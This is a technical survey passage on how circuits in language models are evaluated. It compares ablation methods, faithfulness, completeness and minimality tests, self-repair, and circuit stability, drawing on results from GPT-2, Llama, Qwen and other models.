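Suppose a node's activation is 9 inside a single-quoted string and 11 inside a double-quoted one. A later part of the network subtracts 10 and uses the result, −1 or +1, to distinguish the two kinds of quotation mark. A researcher wants to ablate the node.

Zero ablation sets the node to 0, so the later part reads −10, which is the signal for a single mark at ten times its normal strength. This method is useful for testing whether a circuit can do the task from scratch, without constants supplied by other parts of the network. But performance may collapse because the later part receives a value it never gets in practice, and we can't infer much from such a collapse about how much information the node carried.

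If both marks are equally common, mean ablation sets the node to 10, and the later part reads 0, which favours neither mark. This tests whether the circuit supplies what varies between prompts, given everything they have in common, so the result depends on which prompts are averaged. Mean ablation can still itself cause an error, for example if the later part took 0 to mean that no string was open.

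Resample ablation replaces the node's value with its value on another prompt, so the node only takes values that occur naturally. This tests whether the circuit still gives the original answer when the rest of the network is processing something else. With a random prompt, the node will indicate the wrong mark about half the time. A low score may then mean that the circuit lacks information, or that the wrong signal overrides the information it has. Matched prompts reduce such conflicts, but Gao and colleagues found that they can let a circuit leave out too much.

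Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, when it makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or leaves later parts with contradictory information. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they ask how well the model could have done without the part. Their answer is optimal ablation, which replaces the part's value with the constant that does the least harm:

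$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x;\, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the part fixed at $a$, and $L$ is the loss between the two. Gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, finds $a^*$.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better than this constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best equal it. Random resampling has an expected loss equal to the average loss of the constants it draws, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. All of these methods delete the same information, so any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing.

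Li and Janson ablated single attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation of such a part comes from the replacement value. Ablation with matched prompts came much closer to optimal ablation, which did 88.9% as much damage.

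Whole circuits also scored better under optimal ablation. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits had a KL divergence from the full model 32% lower than the best under matched prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

The circuit search tunes the mask together with the constants that replace the ablated parts, to make the ablated model match the full one. The constants carry no information about the particular prompt, but they may be values that those parts never take on real text, and they can compensate for other things the circuit is missing. A good score therefore shows only that the remaining parts are sufficient when the constants have been fitted to them.

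### Three published circuits under other settings

The replacement value is only one of the choices in an ablation test. Miller and colleagues identify six:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output;
- which value to put in place of the original;
- whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at positions the circuit leaves out;
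- whether to run a normal prompt and put in corrupted values, or run a corrupted prompt and restore normal ones;
- whether to change the circuit or the rest of the network.

Two tests that both seem to measure whether a circuit is sufficient can differ in strictness. If researchers run a normal prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, information about the prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. If they run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's nodes, the restored signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on six methodological choices and found that no two studies matched on all six.

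Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits. Wang and colleagues had described the name-completion circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, but tested it by mean-ablating nodes. This leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including connections that the circuit does not contain. Ablating the edges instead matches the original claim best. When Miller and colleagues did this, scores rose substantially and the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit overshot the model.

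Other changes affected the score too. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position also lowered scores. Prompts that named the two people in one order scored consistently higher than those that used the other. The score also depended on the number of prompts used to compute each mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues added more.

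The second circuit completes Python documentation strings in a small attention-only transformer. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling nodes at every position and measuring how often the correct answer ranked first. With edge ablation, the circuit scored far better under mean ablation than under resampling, so its discoverers could have become more or less confident in it depending on which they chose. Scores fell sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted the circuit to the positions it specified, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the description leaves out.

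The third circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball in Pythia 2.8B. The model picked the right sport about a third of the time when everything was mean-ablated, the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 0% when everything was resampled from a prompt about a player of a different sport, because the replacement values pushed it towards that sport. The circuit's accuracy also dropped to 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where in the model the recall happens and did not claim a complete circuit.

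### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. This goes further than saying that researchers should report their settings.

A clear example is a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position. Resampling preserves this information because positions are the same in every prompt, so a circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the edge.

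ACDC's developers had tested three search algorithms on this transformer and a similar one. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation but ran the algorithms with resampling, and none recovered the circuit in full. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and adapted the two node-based algorithms to work with edges. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

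The same question arises for completing a name, where GPT-2 has to establish that a name comes next before it can choose between Mary and John. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who want the circuit to include this first step should use zero ablation, and those who want only the choice between names should use mean ablation. A mean over the task's own prompts preserves the expectation of a name, because every prompt leads to one. A mean over ordinary text would not preserve it in the same way, so "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless researchers specify the prompts. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about matched prompts. If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random name rather than producing the right name.

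This argument explains only some of the variation in scores. Zero and mean ablation test different things, so a circuit can pass one and fail the other without contradiction. But the number of prompts averaged over doesn't change what the circuit is supposed to do, nor does whether researchers divide before or after averaging. If scores change for those reasons, the measurement is unstable. In other cases, the claim about the circuit determines the method. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit as edges at certain positions should ablate edges and take those positions into account.

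### Scoring across many sizes

A single score also depends on how large the circuit is allowed to be. Mueller and colleagues therefore score a search method over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They plot faithfulness against size and compute two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit the method finds with a fraction $k$ of the edges. CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well the circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures any departure from the full model, so 0 is perfect. A method whose circuits score 1.4 at every size has a CPR of 1.4, which is excellent, and a CMD of 0.4, which is poor. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable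 behaviour.

CMD has its own bias. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method may correctly identify parts that strongly oppose the right answer. If the method ranks parts by the size of their effect, these parts enter the small circuits early and lower those circuits' scores, which worsens the method's CMD.

The benchmark covers four language models and four tasks: name completion, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. EAP-IG, which averages slopes along a path between two inputs, did best overall. On name completion in GPT-2 small, for example, it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen edges. Arora and colleagues used the same score in 2026 to compare attribution methods on the larger Llama 3.1.

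However, a method can have a low CMD even if its very small circuits are unfaithful. The area gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for only about a twentieth of it. A method whose circuits scored 0 at every size up to 5% and a perfect 1 from 10% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.07. On one of the multiple-choice tasks, the best methods had CMDs between 0.05 and 0.09, depending on the model.

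The benchmark also shows how much it helps to search and test with the same ablation. All its tests of language models use matched prompts. On name completion in GPT-2 small, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used matched prompts, 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used an approximate form of optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the matched-prompt search most resembled the test.

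Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a known circuit, and measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. Means scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and matched prompts 0.73, a different order from the main test. Guessing would score about 0.5. These differences are small and come from one artificial model, but they give no sign that matched prompts did much better in the main test because they identify the true circuit more accurately. Exact patching of single edges had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit. They suggest that it did poorly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately.

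### Looking for the worst inputs

Scores averaged over prompts can hide rare but serious failures, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. It keeps the circuit fixed and varies the inputs, whereas adversarial ablation varies which parts are removed.

They tested the name-completion, documentation and greater-than circuits. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the normal prompt, replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output.

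| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Documentation strings | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the means are high. If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for name completion, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used a much harsher ablation. The original matched prompts differed only in the names, while theirs could also differ in the place and the object. The measures differ too, since KL divergence counts every word in the vocabulary and the 87% compares only two names.

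The worst cases for name completion often involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in such contexts, though they did not identify any. For documentation strings, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called `file`. The circuit then tended to predict `file`, although the word did not appear in the normal prompt. The ablation itself introduced this wrong answer, so the failure shows that something outside the circuit can strongly affect the output, but not that it does so on ordinary prompts.

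The greater-than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The worst pairs combined a late year such as 94, which allows few completions, with a corrupted year of 01, which allows almost any. The researchers note that this was predictable from the task.

They also calculated how many samples such a test needs. With 1,282 independent samples, for example, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This guarantee covers percentiles, not the single worst input. It also applies only to the prompts that the researchers sample from, and the name-completion set contained just eight objects.

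### Finding the circuit again

The tests so far take a circuit as given. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) asked whether a search would find the same circuit again. They treat each edge's importance as an average over prompts, which researchers estimate from a sample, as pollsters estimate public opinion.

In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of ablating an edge varied between prompts. The standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's quick estimates often exceeded their mean. A search averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in an edge's average can determine whether it enters the circuit.

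To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one by picking prompts at random with replacement, and repeated the search on each. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models. The circuits' answers also differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts.

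Circuits from newly generated prompts had an average index of 0.79, and circuits from paraphrased prompts 0.80. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust than the choice of individual edges. The averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets.

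Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, two settings of EAP-IG produced greater-than circuits with an index of 0.086. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so this index means they shared three. Yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so comparing their scores would not show that most of their edges were different.

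These circuits are very small, and some matched the model poorly. On name completion in the same model, every setting gave a circuit of 12 edges or fewer that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability is less surprising when a search has not found a working circuit, and larger circuits might overlap more. Méloux and colleagues studied only EAP and its relatives, but they argue that other methods also have to average over prompts and choose a cut-off. They also say that their index counts every edge equally, so it could hide a stable core among edges that vary.

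### Other versions of the same task

A circuit may be stable on one set of prompts and still fail when the same task takes another form. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. For the name-completion task, for example, they added a third person or replaced names with single letters. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then tested circuits containing 5% of the model's edges on other variants of the same task.

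A circuit failed to transfer to another variant if it did clearly worse there than the circuit found on that variant. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. The results depended strongly on the task. Circuits transferred both ways for all 9 pairs when the task was continuing a repeated sequence, but for only 3 of 21 pairs when it was name completion.

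One-way transfer can mean that one circuit contains the other. In the Llama model, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two failed on three. The sharpest drop Rai and colleagues describe came from a task where the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what one box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

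Some of these failures may come from noise in the search for circuits. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but not in the prompts used to find the circuit, which is the variation Méloux and colleagues measured. The overlap between circuits also predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, though it fell to 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the boxes, because overlap and transfer both declined steadily as the positions in the list moved further apart. This suggests that the model handles early and late positions somewhat differently.

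Rai and colleagues also ran a search on a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes. In the Llama model, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither could do the other's task. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The search had merged two mechanisms into one circuit, and a reader could not tell this from its high scores.

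As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which edges seem to matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. The method cleanly separated prompts from different tasks, such as addition and boxes, but was less reliable within a task. For four of the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, it produced circuits that clearly covered different variants, while random grouping did so for two. On the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

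## Completeness, redundancy and minimality

Running a circuit on its own may not reveal a second mechanism that the model uses for the same behaviour. To check whether a circuit is complete, researchers have to disable parts of the full model and see what still works.

### Two copies of one mechanism

Suppose the two routes for closing strings in the earlier example are identical copies of one mechanism. If at least one copy works, the right quotation mark leads the wrong one by 3 logits. If neither works, the lead is 0. A circuit containing only the first copy has a lead of 3, so its faithfulness score is 1. But ablating that copy in the full model leaves the lead at 3, because the second copy still works.

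The second copy stays hidden because the lead is no larger when both copies work than when only one does. If each copy instead added 1.5 to the lead, the circuit alone would produce a lead of only 1.5, and its score of 0.5 would show that something was missing.

A common way to measure completeness is to ablate the whole circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. In the notation of the faithfulness score, this is

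$$c(C) = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N \setminus C$ is the full model with only the circuit ablated. A score of 0 is perfect, because nothing is left once the circuit is gone. The single copy scores 1, the same as a circuit with no parts at all.

Wang and colleagues, who used the two-copy example in 2022, proposed an earlier and stricter definition. They require the circuit and the model to respond alike when researchers remove any part of the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

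$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is the whole first copy, the circuit has nothing left and its lead is 0, while the model still has the second copy and a lead of 3. The difference of 3 exposes the omission.

If $K$ is empty, this formula gives the ordinary difference in performance between circuit and model. If $K$ is the whole circuit, it gives the absolute value of the numerator of the removal score. The stricter definition therefore covers both tests and every partial removal in between.

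Partial removals matter when the two copies share a part. Suppose a node $S$ locates the opening quotation mark and passes its position to both copies, and a researcher proposes a circuit of $S$ and the first copy. The circuit alone has a lead of 3. Ablating the whole circuit from the model leaves a lead of 0, because the second copy no longer gets its input. The removal score is therefore a perfect 0, although the circuit omits the second copy. Wang and colleagues' definition detects the omission when $K$ is the first copy alone. Without $K$, the circuit fails, but the model still has $S$ and the second copy, so its lead stays at 3.

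The stricter definition takes a lot of computation to apply, because even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. A circuit can also meet it without including every node that affects the lead. If two nodes outside the circuit always add 2 and −2 to the lead, they cancel each other out no matter what researchers remove from the circuit, so leaving them out violates neither definition.

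Niels and Iván, two researchers on an AI alignment training programme, raise further objections in a LessWrong forum post. The definition considers only the effect of removing parts of the circuit, so it does not show whether adding a part would improve it. And because the definition includes the case where $K$ is empty, an unfaithful circuit always counts as incomplete, even if its problem is a harmful, unnecessary part. Removing that part can then make the circuit "complete".

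### The name-completion circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small shows how hard it is to establish completeness. In the sentence about Mary and John, the circuit finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other one. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, either by matching the two mentions directly or by identifying a repeated sequence. Four inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative heads make the name they attend to less likely to be the output.

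The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the model's output with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along chosen paths. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they let the change pass through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other attention heads.

The model could still do the task after they ablated all three name movers, so they repeated path patching on the damaged model to see which heads had taken over. They took the eight heads with the largest direct effects and added them to the circuit as backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

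With these heads included, the full circuit passed two kinds of completeness test. The researchers removed random subsets of its heads, and then whole classes such as the name movers, and each time circuit and model gave similar results. They also ran a greedy search, which built up $K$ one node at a time to make the difference as large as possible. This search found subsets whose removal left circuit and model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original gap of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.)

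Something outside the 26 heads therefore matters a lot when certain heads are missing. The subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the subsets had in common. The greedy search gave similarly high incompleteness scores for the reduced circuit, which lacks the backup and negative heads. Including those heads helped with the removals the researchers chose themselves, but not with the worst ones the search found.

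Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation without ablating anything. If the model picks the name that is not repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the claim about repeated names, although the researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. On the prompts that repeated both names, the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

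### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have removed. Unlike in the two-copy case, the substitute may do little until the removal. In Niels and Iván's toy example, node $B_1$ does part of a task and suppresses node $B_2$, which could do the same job. Removing $B_1$ lets $B_2$ take over.

Suppose $B_1$ normally adds 3 to the lead of the right answer and $B_2$ adds 0.2, but $B_2$ adds 2.8 when $B_1$ is missing. Removing $B_1$ lowers the lead from 3.2 to 2.8, so $B_1$ seems to contribute only 0.4, although it supplied almost all of the lead. Removing $B_2$ lowers the lead by 0.2. A researcher who removes one node at a time will conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both lowers the lead to 0.

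Self-repair can also mislead a search that removes parts one at a time, as ACDC does. With a threshold of 0.5, such a search would drop whichever of these two nodes it tested first and then have to keep the other. If it tested $B_1$ first, it would report a circuit that contains $B_2$ and passes a test of sufficiency, even though $B_2$ does very little in the intact model.

In GPT-2 small, path patching and ablation gave very different estimates of a name mover head's importance. Path patching held the other attention heads fixed and showed large direct effects. When ablation allowed the other heads to respond, the model's performance barely dropped. A small effect under ablation therefore does not show that a component contributes nothing in the intact model.

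Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that dropout caused the backup behaviour. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks that still work when parts are missing. Layer normalisation could also contribute to self-repair. Removing a large contribution can shrink the residual stream, and rescaling the stream to its standard size then amplifies whatever is left.

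Whether a complete circuit should include backups depends on what the circuit is for. In the toy example, $B_2$ supplies only 0.2 of a lead of 3.2, so someone explaining the model's ordinary behaviour could reasonably leave it out. Someone trying to disable the behaviour would need to include it, because the behaviour would persist without $B_1$. Wang and colleagues' definition requires the backups. Niels and Iván call this a design decision and see arguments on both sides.

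### When is every part necessary?

The whole model is always a complete circuit, so researchers also ask whether a circuit is minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary parts.

Removing each node in turn would be too crude a test. In the two-copy network, a circuit containing both copies survives the loss of any single node, so every node would look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether a node matters after some other nodes have gone. For each node $v$ in the circuit, there should be a set $K$ of other nodes for which

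$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. For a node in the first copy, $K$ can be the whole second copy. The first copy then has to do all the work, and removing the node breaks it.

For most heads in the name-completion circuit, the researchers chose $K$ to be the rest of the head's class. Every head passed, but the threshold was low enough that some passed by changing the gap by only about 1% of its original size.

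Niels and Iván show that the result of the minimality test can depend on how finely researchers divide the network. In their example, node $A$ does the task perfectly alone, and node $O$ always outputs 0. Removing $O$ never changes anything, so the circuit of $A$ and $O$ is not minimal. But suppose $O$ consists of two parts, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1, and researchers treat them as separate nodes. Removing either part leaves the other uncancelled, which ruins the answer. Each node now passes the test, so the circuit counts as minimal, although the network computes the same thing as before and $A$ could still do the task alone.

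The test fails because it checks nodes one at a time, while the unnecessary part is a pair. Niels and Iván argue that researchers should test every group of nodes, but there are again a vast number of combinations. Dividing the network more finely can also make a minimal circuit non-minimal. If a separate node first adds the +1 and −1, it always outputs 0, so researchers can remove it without loss. Claims that every node in a circuit is necessary are therefore hard to compare between circuits divided differently, such as one made of whole attention heads and one made of single neurons.

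### Testing six published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues used statistical tests, rather than judgement, to decide how large an effect must be before it counts. They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. Two came from small trained transformers, one for continuing a repeated sequence (the induction circuit) and one for completing documentation strings. The other two were the name-completion and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small.

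The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should outperform the other about equally often, so the circuit passes if it outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. Because the test doesn't measure the size of the differences, a circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

The independence test checks completeness by ablating the circuit and measuring whether the remaining network's performance still varies with the full model's from prompt to prompt. If it does, some information about the task has survived. This test is stricter than the removal score, because average performance can fall to zero while the remaining network still does slightly better on the prompts where the full model performs well.

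To test minimality, Shi and colleagues first measured how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the output. They did this by adding random paths to the circuit and removing one edge at a time from those paths. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if there is statistical evidence that removing it changes the output no more than removing most of these random edges does.

The circuits from compiled transformers behaved as expected. Of the other four, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the documentation circuit passed only the minimality test. The name-completion and greater-than circuits failed all three tests (equivalence, independence and minimality). A pass is weak evidence, because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to find a problem. The researchers did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real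 differences.

A circuit can fail these tests without being arbitrary. The name-completion and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit, could be removed with little change in faithfulness.

Differences in method may explain why the second figure seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributes something. Shi and colleagues test edges instead of heads, and they do not first remove any substitutes. They therefore count an edge as unnecessary if it matters only when another is missing, and some of the dispensable edges may belong to backup heads.

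Shi and colleagues also found that removing the name-completion or greater-than circuit could do more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when they replaced ablated activations with values from matched prompts, but not when they set them to zero. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to establish its quality.

### Twenty edges and several thousand

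Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found a large gap between the number of edges that a task needs to work and the number whose removal breaks it. They studied how models predict whether a person or a thing comes next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by a thing, such as a storm. They took the average logit of about 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

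They tested four models with up to about 4 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the 45% to 50% of 9,532 matched prompt pairs where the model leaned towards people after the first prompt and things after the second. They used EAP-IG to rank the connections between attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output, then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness score of at least 0.85. Qwen 3 needed 1.74% of its connections, while the other models needed 7% to 13%.

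The necessity test ablated only the 20 highest-ranked connections and left the rest of the model running. Comparison tests ablated other sets of 20 from the next 180 connections in the ranking, including groups of neighbours and 100 random samples.

| Model | Connections in the sufficient circuit | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Faithfulness without the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
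| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The top 20 connections clearly stand out from the rest, but they do not necessarily carry out the task. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer is among the most important. That layer has little direct effect on the final choice between people and things, and Punzo and colleagues think it prepares information about the verb for later layers. Cutting such a connection would disable everything that depends on it, just as removing the shared node $S$ disabled both copies in the toy network.

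These results also show how misleading the removal score can be. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of just those 20 connections would have an almost perfect completeness score of 0.014, but the smallest circuit the researchers found to be sufficient has 1,342 connections.

Punzo and colleagues also looked for backup circuits by deleting the whole sufficient circuit and searching the rest of the model again. No new circuit scored above 0.0005. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best new circuit scored between 0.016 and 0.056, depending on the model. This second result adds little, because the whole model had already failed without those 20 connections, and a circuit within it could do much better only by excluding parts that hurt performance on the task.

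The first search would also miss a backup that relies on the deleted connections for its input. The researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out every form of distributed redundancy, and that finding a backup might require a different search objective, different data or a much larger set of edges.

Punzo and colleagues also tested the circuits on prompts with different sentences and expected answers, using named people and things instead of common nouns. The full GPT-2 small chose the right category 86% of the time, but its circuit did so only 5% of the time. The other full models scored between 84% and 94%, and their circuits between 17% and 52%. The researchers conclude that parts of the models outside the circuits handle some aspects of the distinction.

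### A task spread over many heads

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a mechanism in which almost no single part is necessary. The prompt gives examples of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. In the main model, Qwen3-4B, about 90 reader heads attend to examples of the same class and copy their labels. Another two dozen heads, called brakes, push against the most recent label. The researchers measure performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

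The test of whether the identified heads were enough kept 67 of the model's 1,152 heads, together with the late MLP layers. It replaced the outputs of all other heads, but only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. Earlier positions ran normally, including the steps that store information about the examples. The test therefore covers how the model reads that information but not how it stores it.

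The result depended heavily on the replacement value. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the margin on labels such as "foo" and "bar" fell from 0.55 to −0.88. A random set of 67 heads gave −0.79 and keeping no heads gave −0.81, so the test could not distinguish the proposed circuit from a random one. These averages were so far from the heads' usual outputs on the task that later layers received inputs unlike those they normally process.

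Averages over similar prompts did distinguish the circuit from random sets, but the researchers at first calculated them incorrectly. The dataset contained each prompt twice, with different pairs of labels, and they mixed the two versions when averaging. This could move the margin by up to 1 in either direction. For an expanded circuit of 79 heads, the margin was 0.49 above the intact model's in the faulty test and 0.28 below it after the correction.

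The table gives the margins from the corrected test, in which each replacement came from another prompt that used the same labels. "Rare labels" are invented words such as "zorp" and "quil".

| Heads kept at the final position | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
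| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The researchers found the additional heads for the 189-head circuit by studying prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". They regard this circuit as complete within the layers that matter, because removing the other heads in those layers no longer lowers the margin. But the circuit produces a larger margin than the intact model, because many of the heads it leaves out reduce the margin.

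A removal test gave the circuit better support. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, ablating the same 189 heads at the final position lowered the margin by 0.61 for "foo" and "bar". Ablating every head lowered it by 0.60, so by this measure the other heads contributed almost nothing without the circuit.

The researchers say their account differs from a sparse circuit in minimality. Removing the most important single reader lowers the margin by 0.09, but removing 20 readers together lowers it by 0.74. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs contributions from at least seven heads.

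Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin on rare labels by 0.89. When the researchers also quadrupled the output of the other three, the loss shrank only to 0.46, which suggests that the 17 carry information that the three lack. Testing heads one at a time can miss their combined effect. In a Llama model, no single head in the later layers changed the margin by more than 0.12, but removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90.

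The researchers did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, in which a head is necessary if removing it has an effect once certain other heads have been removed. Some of the heads that seem dispensable in the intact model might pass this test.

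## How a small circuit can pass without being the model's own

Learning a mask is a kind of training, even though the model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent may reach a low task loss by keeping the parts the model uses for the task, or an equally low loss by assembling a new solution from parts the model uses for other things.

A search can find a small circuit that passes without being the model's own because there are far more candidate circuits than possible answer keys. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, but only 1,024 possible answer keys for a task that requires one of two answers for each of ten names.

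### Masks on random networks

A network with random weights has no learned mechanism to find. If a mask makes such a network good at a task, the ability must have come from choosing the mask. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to small image classifiers with random weights, setting some of the weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged.

One task was to recognise handwritten digits, which an untrained network gets right about 10% of the time. The researchers trained the network and noted which weights ended up large. They then reset every weight to its random starting value and deleted all but the ones that had ended up large. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%. When they also deleted weights whose sign had changed during training, accuracy reached 80%, and when they replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign, it reached 86%.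 On small colour photographs in ten classes, the last two methods reached 24% and 41%.

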